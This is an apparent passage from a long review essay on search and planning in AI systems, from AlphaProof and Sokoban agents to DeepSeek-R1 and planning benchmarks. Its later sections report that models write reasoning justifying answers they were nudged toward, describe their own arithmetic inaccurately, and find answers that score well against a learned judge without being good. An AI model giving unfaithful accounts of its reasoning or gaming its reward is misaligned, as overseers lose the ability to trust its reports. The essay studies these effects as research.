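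At the 2024 Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The comparison favors the systems in one respect, because some of their solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People also translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. The journal article on AlphaProof appeared in November 2025, and Nature Asia (2025) noted that the researchers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

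Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. If a translation drops a condition, AlphaProof can give a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This does little harm during training, since the proof is still correct, but it matters a great deal to someone who wanted an answer to the original problem.

AlphaProof also weakens the distinction between searching and training, because its training was part of the search for one particular proof. During the contest, it generated variations of the problem it was working on, tried to prove them, and trained on the results until it could solve the original.

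### Iterated amplification

Most things people want from AI can't be checked automatically, as proofs can with Lean or game results can with the rules of Go. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. They worried that training on an easier substitute for the real goal could lead to bad behavior. Their method builds answers to hard questions out of answers to easier ones. They describe it as closely related to expert iteration, but without an external reward.

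*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version of this method. Amp(M) stands for a person answering a question with the help of a model, M. Training M to imitate Amp(M) makes M a better assistant, and the process repeats.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast system | The network | The model M |
| Slower, better process | Tree search guided by the network | A person who consults M |
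| Training | Imitate the search's visit shares | Imitate the person's assisted answers |
| Outside check | Who won the game | None |

Suppose a person has to decide whether a robot's plan for moving a box is acceptable. The person asks the model which route the box will take, what stands in the way and whether any of it would break, then combines the answers into a verdict. Training then teaches the model to give that verdict immediately. In the next round, the person can judge a plan for clearing a whole building by asking one question about each box. The hope is that the model learns to judge plans no person could check alone, while each step still depends on a person's judgment.

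The model also learns whatever the slower process gets wrong. If the person never asks about the sleeping cat, the model learns to approve plans that ignore it. In the next round, the person receives a one-word approval for each box and can no longer see that a question is missing. Small errors of imitation could build up in the same way. The 2020 overview's full proposal has Amp(M) oversee the model during training. This might catch a model that departs from the person's answers, but it would miss errors that Amp(M) and the model share.

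AlphaGo Zero has some protection against this. A search that keeps overrating a move will lose games because of it, and those losses correct the network's values. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network imitated its teacher without any such correction. It never learned to prefer the quicker checkmate, because the teacher's labels did not distinguish quicker forced mates from slower ones.

Ruoss and colleagues saw a safety advantage in imitation, because a network that copies a teacher is unlikely to become much better than the teacher and surprise people with new abilities. This argument is reasonable for a single round of distillation, but much less reassuring for a loop that builds a stronger teacher each time, which is how AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beating every earlier version of AlphaGo. Christiano and colleagues showed that iterated amplification could learn complex behavior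 in algorithmic tasks. Those tasks have definite right answers, so success on them is weak evidence that a person's judgment about a robot's plan would survive many rounds of imitation.

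## Look-ahead found inside chess and Sokoban networks

A chess network that runs without a search program could still have learned something like search, because it processes the position through many layers of calculation before producing a move. Some of those layers might perform look-ahead, using information about future moves to choose the present one. Or the network might rely on a vast number of rules of thumb about the current position. Either could explain strong play, so researchers have looked inside the networks.

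### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a large set of numbers. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from those numbers, such as where a player will move two turns from now. If its predictions are accurate, the numbers probably contain that information. But the probe might have learned to work out the answer itself, so researchers keep it simple and compare it with a probe trained on a network with random weights, or on the board position alone.

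Even a very accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers alter some of the numbers inside the network while it is running and check whether its behavior changes as predicted. They may set numbers to zero, swap in numbers from a different position, or push them in a chosen direction (called steering). Any of these changes can damage the network, so a good experiment also makes similar changes elsewhere and compares the effects.

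### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues applied both tools to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, without its usual tree search. The network had learned to imitate the results of search, much as AlphaGo Zero's had. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers know where to look.

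The researchers wanted positions that rules of thumb would not solve. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 in which Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, a much smaller network gave each of those moves at most 10%, and the opponent's reply was easy to predict.

In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting Black's reply. If the network looks ahead, what it stores about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

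To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the correct move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing its internal values for one square with those from the changed position. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

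In layer 10, swapping the numbers for the third move's destination reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to bring a probability of 50% down to 13%. The researchers repeated the swap for every other square except the first move's destination and the square they had changed. The most influential of these squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would bring 50% down to 37%.

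Parts of the network called attention heads move information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The strength of that connection is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%.

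Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between, including 29 for rooks and 22 for knights. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square through the heads for the piece that would move there. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This experiment is the most persuasive because the piece is not yet on that square. A rule of thumb about the present position would be unlikely to depend on what a rook could do from h4 when no rook is there.

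Finally, a probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a random network.

These results are good evidence of look-ahead in the selected puzzles, but they provide little evidence about ordinary positions. The selection also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection, and the effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues also examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

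Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which Leela was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Disrupting what the network stored about the third move of one line often made it more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the later moves in each line make Leela more or less likely to choose its first move, which is close to comparing two candidates.

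Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, although the probe's accuracy on these was low. The heads involved varied with the type of position. One mattered more when checkmate was near and another when it was not. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, and a network that uses different heads for different kinds of position looks less like a general search procedure.

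### Solutions that the network discards

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows that Leela's network, unlike a classical search program, sometimes finds a winning move but doesn't play it. The researchers passed the numbers from each layer directly to the part of the network that outputs moves, to see what it would have played if it had stopped there. The resulting players had Elo ratings of 1,082 after the eleventh layer and 2,268 after the last.

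In many puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the network's final output was wrong. The researchers used filters like those of the 2024 study to collect 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

Look-ahead still seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the connection in layer 12 again made the correct move less likely. But 87.3% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers concluded that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the result of look-ahead.

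They tested this by steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same steering, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved without steering, so the steering did more than recover solutions the network had already found. Bold moves are correct more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so steering the network toward them would improve its puzzle results for that reason alone. The late layers that discard these solutions also add more than 1,000 rating points in normal play.

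When the researchers ran the search that the network had learned to imitate, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training goal was not at fault. Positions like these were probably too rare in training for the network to learn the exception.

Leela also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that compared the two estimates would nearly always have corrected the mistake, but the policy network outputs its move without comparing them.

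### A Sokoban agent that improves with extra time

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner usually stays there and can make the level impossible. Like STRIPS planning, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban levels with four boxes in an eight-by-eight space. It received rewards for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step. They gave it no search procedure or model of how the boxes move. The network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its own earlier activity back in. It runs three layers three times before each step and carries the results over to the next step.

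The agent solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 84% for an agent built to simulate future positions. When the researchers held it still for up to ten steps at the start, giving it more time to compute but no new information, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels.

Ordinary search still did better on the hardest levels, given enough time. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in 10 hours.

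Guez and his co-authors judged planning by behavior, arguing that an agent has the main characteristics of a planner if it handles new situations, learns from little data and benefits from extra time, whatever happens inside it. This test is a reasonable way to compare agents, but it cannot show whether their agent considers future moves, because extra time would also help a network that was slowly combining rules of thumb.

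### Plans laid out on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of this design. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. The simplest probes read only the network's internal values for that square, yet they did far better than probes that read the board.

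When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once over the first few steps, extending forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The researchers also saw the network revise its routes. In one level it replaced an impossible direct route with a longer one, and in another it assigned a box to a different target.

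They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that its plan would follow the long route. The table shows how often the agent took the long route to solve the level.

| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | Agent pushes a box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Random changes, range over the layers | 28–34% | 4–32% |

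This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which a route improved.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Interventions on these levels were less reliable. Attempts to change a box's direction succeeded 49% of the time, or 83% counting any new direction that did not obviously ruin the level. Once the researchers stopped interfering, the agent usually formed and followed a better plan.

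Extra computing time helps the Sokoban agent because without it, the agent sometimes pushes its first box onto a target too early and blocks the rest of the level. The agent also gains time by walking in a circle without touching a box. It does this mostly in the first five steps, and its plan improves faster during the circles than at comparable moments. Holding it still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained a version with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, it replaced many of the circles with waiting. Training therefore taught the agent when to keep computing, a decision that Newell and Simon considered central to intelligence.

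Taufeeque and his co-authors distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each and picking the one with the highest value. They found no number in the network that represented the value of a plan. The extra time a level needed also did not match the number of positions that A*, a classical best-first search, examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

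### How a route grows and disappears

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, laid over the board. They identified 59 of these as path channels. In one path channel, for example, a high number on a square might mean that a box there will move right.

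Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%.

In a simplified example, a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 5. The route takes four pushes to the right, one from each of squares 1 to 4.

| Stage | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (target) |
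|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | | | Right | |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Right | |

The network first marks the squares next to the important objects. Fixed patterns of weights then extend each mark to the neighboring square, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two ends meet. The patterns that let a route turn a corner are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something is in the way.

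If a wall blocks a route, the network places a negative number where the route would hit the wall. The same patterns that extend routes then carry the negative number back toward the box, erasing the route's marks along the way, so that a route in another direction can replace it. The researchers describe this as a form of backtracking.

Sometimes two routes from a box are equally good. The channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the route with slightly stronger activation soon shuts off the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

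The researchers used this account to help the network solve larger levels. In the 2024 study, a version adapted to larger boards had failed on zigzag corridors 16 or more squares on a side, no matter how much extra time it had. In 2025 the team multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which made long routes more stable. The network then solved a level 40 squares on a side, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. The main features also appeared in four other networks the team trained separately.

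Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers in the path channels behave somewhat like values, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. In 2024 they had failed to find a value for each plan, which is compatible with this argument because each number belongs to a single square and direction. The numbers do not measure a route's length, even though every step reduced the agent's reward in training. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects to the target first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

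They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. Whether the term fits depends on how strictly one defines "optimizer". The network builds and repairs routes to a target, but nobody has found it ranking complete plans by quality.

In October 2026, Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026). The teams had no web access and were not given the findings of the 2025 paper by Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung divided that paper into 11 findings, of which the teams recovered 8.33 on average. The teams did best on findings that can be made with probes, and did not discover that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends.

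This adds little independent evidence. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and the experimental setup came from the earlier one. The language models behind the AI agents date from 2026, so their training data may have included the 2025 paper. But memorization alone is unlikely to explain the result, because other research systems using some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

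### Compared with classical search

The two networks do only parts of what Newell and Simon meant by generating and testing candidates.

| | Classical search program | Leela's policy network | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Stored as separate situations or plans | Signs of two lines of play in some puzzles | Competing routes for a box, but no complete alternative plans found |
| Evaluation | A goal test or a score for each candidate | Future moves affect the choice, but how is unknown | Routes gain or lose strength, with no known score for a whole plan |
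| Backtracking | Returns to an earlier choice | Unknown | Negative numbers erase a failed route |
| Limit | Time and memory | One pass through 15 layers | Nine layers of computation per step, plus time gained by walking in circles |
| Changing the goal | A person replaces the test | Not shown | New target positions work, but a new kind of task is untested |

The Sokoban agent differs most from a classical search program in how it stores possibilities. On an eight-by-eight board with no inner walls, four boxes and a player can be in about 38 million arrangements. A classical program moves through these one at a time and records each one it reaches. The network represents routes on the current board, so it can extend several at once without listing the arrangements they would lead to. This saves much work, but a route that looks clear on the present board may be blocked once another box has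 moved. Separate long-term channels solve part of this problem by storing a second box's route until the first box has passed.

The goal is only partly separate from the rest of the network. The targets are part of the network's input, so moving one changes the plan. Bush and colleagues also saw sensible plans in levels with additional boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appeared partway through. But the aim of putting boxes on targets is built into the weights that start and extend routes. A user of the General Problem Solver could replace the goal and keep the same method. Making this agent push boxes away from targets would probably require retraining it or editing those weights.

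As with MuZero, nothing in either network's training encouraged it to protect things that did not affect its results. The Sokoban agent's board shows only walls, floors, boxes, targets and the agent, so a vase could not appear on it.

Both networks are small by current standards: Leela's has 109 million parameters and the Sokoban agent's has about 1.3 million. They also play games in which planning is unusually useful. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in an agent playing a simple version of Pac-Man, but it remained an open question whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Both main networks also keep separate numbers for each square of the board, so they can naturally store a plan as a map, which researchers can easily find. A language model has no such map, so a researcher looking for a plan inside one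 must first work out where it might be.

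## Language models that reason step by step

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through its layers and produces a probability for every possible next token. Search could therefore happen inside the network, during the pass that produces a single token, or in the text itself, where a model that writes out its reasoning can propose an idea, check it and try another before it answers.

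### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for plans inside a network, because a poet who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had broken the network's activity into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

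When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead and chose different words to lead up to it. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

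The network represented two candidates for the last word at once, which is a little like search. Features for the rhyming sound had activated both words, so both already rhymed. Part of the test was therefore built into the generator, as in Newell and Simon's algebra example. But there is no sign that the network drafted a line for each word and compared the results.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposes two criteria for telling planning from improvisation. First, a feature must favor a particular later token. Second, suppressing that feature early must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later token from the text. If a feature affects the later token only when the model writes it, the model is improvising.

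By these criteria, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, did not plan the same couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for the rhyme sound and for the idea of compulsion combined only at the end to produce "habit". The researchers then examined 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36.

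In one of the 13 cases, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. It wrote a comma after the list's name, leaving room for an instruction to sort by item 1 (the second item, since Python counts from 0). When the researchers suppressed the features for that "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

Another task involved tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The version of Gemma that had not been trained to follow instructions had features leading toward the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and others leading toward 1 + 2(n − 1), which it wrote. Suppressing the features for the wrong formula made it write the correct one. With n = 2 the formulas give 4 and 3, so trying that value would have exposed the mistake, but nothing suggests that the model tested either formula.

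### Storing a rhyme and writing toward it

Later studies reach different conclusions about how common such planning is, partly because they use different standards for what counts as planning. A model might store the rhyme without using it, use it only to choose the last word, or also choose earlier words that lead up to it.

Storing an upcoming rhyme is fairly common in large models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three families of models and could identify the upcoming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest model of each family. Replacing that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts with Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect on any other model. The other models relied on the last word of the first line to produce a rhyme, so they made little use of the information at the line break.

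Evidence on the words leading up to a rhyme is mixed. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have contained clues to it. Steering a model toward another rhyme also changed the middle of its line. For example, one model wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

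Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found much less of this in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Steering could change the rhyme in the larger models, but the new lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the old ones had. But the researchers were still steering the model when it filled in the last word, which could have hidden a weak contribution from the rest of the line.

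They found clearer planning over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

These experiments are good evidence that some models choose a word in advance and write toward it. This is closer to the Logic Theorist's method of working backward from a theorem than to a search through possible sentences. A model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, one pass through its layers, however hard the problem is. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system with this limit cannot reason in a principled way on its own. A model can get around the limit by writing more tokens, since each one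 adds another pass and extends the record of what it has worked out so far.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length

Developers first got models to write out their reasoning by asking them to, or by training them on examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason at length from little more than a check on its final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning:

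1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts, each with some reasoning followed by an answer.
3. The program rewards correct answers and the required layout. It does not check the reasoning.
4. Training makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely.

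The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from their answers. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

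DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million attempts in total. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and partway through training it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. While solving one equation it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

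R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, further rounds of training, and a reward for keeping to one language.

DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo Zero used. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, the company gave this up early on, partly because it could not easily train the value model needed to guide the search. A position in Go has at most 361 legal moves, and AlphaGo Zero could learn the value of positions from millions of finished games. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a partial argument is hard to score because it may be one line away from a proof or rest on a mistake in the first line. AlphaProof could use tree search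 in mathematics because Lean checks every step.

Another reason DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning was that a model trained heavily against such a judge tends to find answers that score well without being good. It did use them to judge helpfulness and safety, which no program can check, but only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training could cause the same problem.

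R1's training is still a form of generate-and-test, in which the model writes whole attempts and a program tests them. After training, nobody supplies the correct answer, so the model has to do any further testing in the text it writes.

The finished model varies how much it writes. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% overall, compared with 24.7% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, which wrote about 700 tokens per problem. When GPT-4o answered each AIME problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A model can correct its earlier mistakes within a long chain of reasoning, which it can't do across separate attempts.

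### Four habits from classical search

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for four habits in written reasoning. Their main test was Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. One of their examples uses 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. The wording in the table is invented.

| Habit | Example | Classical counterpart |
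|---|---|---|
| Verification | (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32, so this works | Applying the goal test |
| Backtracking | 25 + 30 = 55, and 3 and 4 can't turn that into 32, so try something else | Returning to an earlier choice |
| Setting subgoals | First make 8, then multiply it by 4 | The General Problem Solver's subgoals |
| Backward chaining | 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8 | The Logic Theorist's work from the theorem back |

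Kanishk Gandhi and his co-authors trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on this game with the same reinforcement learning. Both started out poor at it, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen had shown all four habits more often than Llama.

To test whether that was a coincidence, the researchers first trained Llama on examples of reasoning with these habits, written by another language model, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The table shows Llama's results after different kinds of preparation.

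| Preparation | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or meaningless filler as long as the real examples | About 30–35% |
| Reasoning with all four habits and mostly correct answers | About as good as Qwen, or better |
| Reasoning with all four habits but only wrong answers | As good as with correct answers |

The filler result shows that length alone was not enough. The last row is more surprising, but it makes sense if reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does in some of its successful attempts. Training can't reward backtracking if a model never backtracks, but a model that has learned to backtrack from bad examples can learn during training when backtracking helps.

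After Llama had learned all four habits together, training made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoals and backward chaining less common. This is probably because the game is small enough that trying one combination after another works fairly well. There are at most 3,888 ways to combine four numbers step by step, and an ordinary program could try them all almost instantly. In a larger problem space, losing the habits that direct a search would hurt performance much more. The experiment used only small models and mainly one game, so it is strong evidence about what helps a model learn Countdown, but weaker evidence about reasoning in general.

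Even large reasoning models don't explore systematically. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model sometimes gets stuck in a mistaken line of reasoning. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on average, but it solved 90% at least once in 64 attempts, so on some problems it could find the right approach but often didn't. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested R1 on a task in which players discover new elements by combining old ones. R1 did nearly as well as people, but it tried more new combinations that failed than people or OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did, and no more that worked.

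A best-first search program keeps a list of the situations it has yet to explore, whereas a language model's only record is its own text. The model may fail to return to an alternative it mentioned thousands of tokens earlier, or try the same one twice, and it is not guaranteed to cover every possibility.

### Classical puzzles and planning contests

In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and river crossings once the puzzles were large enough. Critics replied that some of the river crossings had no solution, and that the models could reach their output limit before writing out every move in the Tower of Hanoi.

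The arithmetic supports the second objection for the largest towers. A puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. At ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, five times the longest answer that DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero in training. Listing the moves is also a poor test of search, because a short rule determines every move and a solver who knows it only has to apply it without mistakes.

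In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with three classical planners on 360 new problems, which they generated in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The paper's current version includes models from 2026. The problems use a standard planning language that, like STRIPS, gives each action preconditions and effects. Each model had one attempt per problem and could not use other software, while the classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. A separate program checked the models' plans, and any valid plan counted, however long.

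The researchers also replaced all the names in the problems with random strings. This doesn't affect a classical planner, which doesn't use the meanings of names, but a language model can no longer use what it learned in training about trucks or elevators.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
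| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Earlier studies' conclusion that language models could not plan is now out of date, though GPT-3.5's score shows why they reached it. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. The newest model in the table is from early 2026, so the table does not show what later models can do.

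Gemini's lead over the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, comes from two domains with repetitive solutions, one about making sandwiches for children and one about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 problems in these domains, and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. Scorpion Maidu was clearly ahead in Sokoban, by 22 to 15, and in coordinating planetary rovers, by 31 to 16.

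The models' written reasoning helps explain this pattern. In problems about stacking blocks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This method needs hardly any search and avoids the Sussman anomaly, although it can move blocks unnecessarily. In Newell and Simon's terms, it replaces search with knowledge. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, as one would expect if it had to search more to make up for missing knowledge.

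The model could still recognize some domains by their structure after every name had changed, and it often identified Sokoban. But it never identified four of the eight domains, and its total on those four fell by only 7, from 141 to 134. Remembering familiar puzzles therefore does not explain most of its success.

Classical planners still have two large advantages over language models. They use orders of magnitude less energy, often solving a problem in seconds on a single processor core. Some can also guarantee the shortest plan, which no method that relies only on a language model is known to do.

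*PDDLCoder* (2026) combines the two approaches. A language model translates a problem from ordinary language into the planning language, and a classical planner then solves it. This system matched or beat the alternatives on all but one of the open-weight models tested. Models that planned by written reasoning alone still had trouble as the number of objects grew. The language model does the job that a human encoder did for the General Problem Solver, including selecting what goes into the problem description.

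### How close this comes to heuristic search

Both places where a language model might search have something that produces candidates, but only written reasoning clearly contains tests.

| | Inside the network | In written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | Features that favor particular later words | The model's own suggestions |
| Test | No separate test found | The model's written checks, which may be wrong |
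| Limit | One pass through the layers per token | The maximum length of the text |
| What the test leaves out | Unknown | May still affect the answer if the model thinks of it |

Written reasoning is heuristic search in Newell and Simon's broad sense, at least when a model proposes several approaches and checks them. The model's heuristics are unusually rich because they come from a vast amount of human writing, but it keeps records and tests its results less reliably than a classical program does.

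Unlike STRIPS, a language model asked to plan how to move a box may choose a route around a vase even if the goal doesn't mention the vase. It can do this because it has learned what vases are and that people dislike breaking them. If the objects had random names, the model couldn't apply that knowledge, and even with ordinary names it isn't guaranteed to. R1-Zero's training rewarded only correct answers and their layout, so it gave the model no incentive to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase.

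### Whether the reasoning shows how a model got its answer

A model's written reasoning may not be an accurate record of how it reached its answer, though people may be tempted to read it as one. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer. The models often wrote reasoning that justified that answer, which suggests that they had settled on it before explaining it. Newer reasoning models do this too.

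The Anthropic researchers found a similar mismatch when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Because this explanation came after the answer, it is weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes before answering.

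Written reasoning must still contribute to the answer. R1 solved far more problems once it had learned to write at length, and meaningless filler did not help Llama in the Countdown experiment. When a problem takes more steps than the network can perform in one pass, at least some of the computation has to pass through the text.

But the useful parts of a model's written reasoning can be hard to read. When DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping to one language, the model performed slightly worse. As Qwen got better at Countdown, it stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another. It presumably still checked each result, but it no longer put the checks into words.

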